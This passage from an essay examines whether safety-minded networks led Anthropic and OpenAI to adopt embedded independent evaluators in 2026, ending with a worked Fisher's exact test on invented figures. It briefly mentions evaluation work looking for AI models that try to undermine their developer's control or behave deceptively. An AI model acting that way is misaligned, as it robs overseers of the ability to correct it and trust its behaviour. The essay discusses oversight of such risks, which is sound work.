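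In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for evaluators to have much deeper access, like an employee's, and to work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. He said that Anthropic would do this whether or not others did, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September in response to Anthropic's.

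There are several plausible causes. People in the network had argued for years that testing a finished model was not enough. The break-in at Hugging Face then gave them a strong example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Coxon's resignation, four days before Altman's pledge, had put the companies under public pressure. They also signed an accord with the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The network probably supplied the idea, while events made the companies more willing to accept it. Altman also seems to have made his pledge to imitate Anthropic, or at least to avoid seeming less careful.

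The two companies carried out their pledges differently. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which has no known tie to the network.

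In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, but each had a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

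Anthropic, the company with more ties, gave deeper access, as we would expect if the network had influence. But its founders may have wanted outside scrutiny anyway, and it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI let in more of the network's evaluators than a company trying to keep the network out would have.

It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators change what the companies do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the public got more information than it would otherwise have had. But METR can't make Anthropic act on those conclusions.

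A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The lack of a veto addresses part of this criticism, but the best evidence against it would be a case in which METR objected and Anthropic delayed or changed something it had wanted to do.

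### Why ten companies are too few

Suppose a researcher avoids all these problems and finds ten independent companies, five with many ties and five with few. The numbers are invented.

| | Adopted the policy | Did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Many ties | 4 | 1 |
| Few ties | 1 | 4 |

An adoption rate of 80% against 20% looks impressive. To check whether it could be a coincidence, we can use Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong. Five of the ten companies adopted the policy, and there are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten. In 25 of these, four of the five adopters have many ties, and in one, all five do. If ties made no difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the network's influence would be

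(25 + 1) / 252 ≈ 0.10

Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05 before they rule out coincidence. With twice as many companies and the same adoption rates, it would be about 0.01. With only ten companies, the result also depends heavily on how we classify each one. Moving one adopter from the group with many ties to the group with few, where OpenAI has arguably belonged since November 2023, would raise the probability to 0.26.

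A result above 0.05 doesn't show that ties are unimportant, because a small study can easily miss a large effect. If ties raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 80%, a study of five companies with many ties and five with few would get a result below 0.05 only about 38% of the time.

The test also assumes that each company decides independently, which AI companies clearly do not. If three of them adopt a framework because the first one did, they provide little more evidence than one company would. Counting more decisions at each company would help less than it might seem, because those decisions may be related too. A chief executive who worries about AI is likely to want both a safety framework and outside evaluators. The test also can't rule out selection, however many companies it includes.
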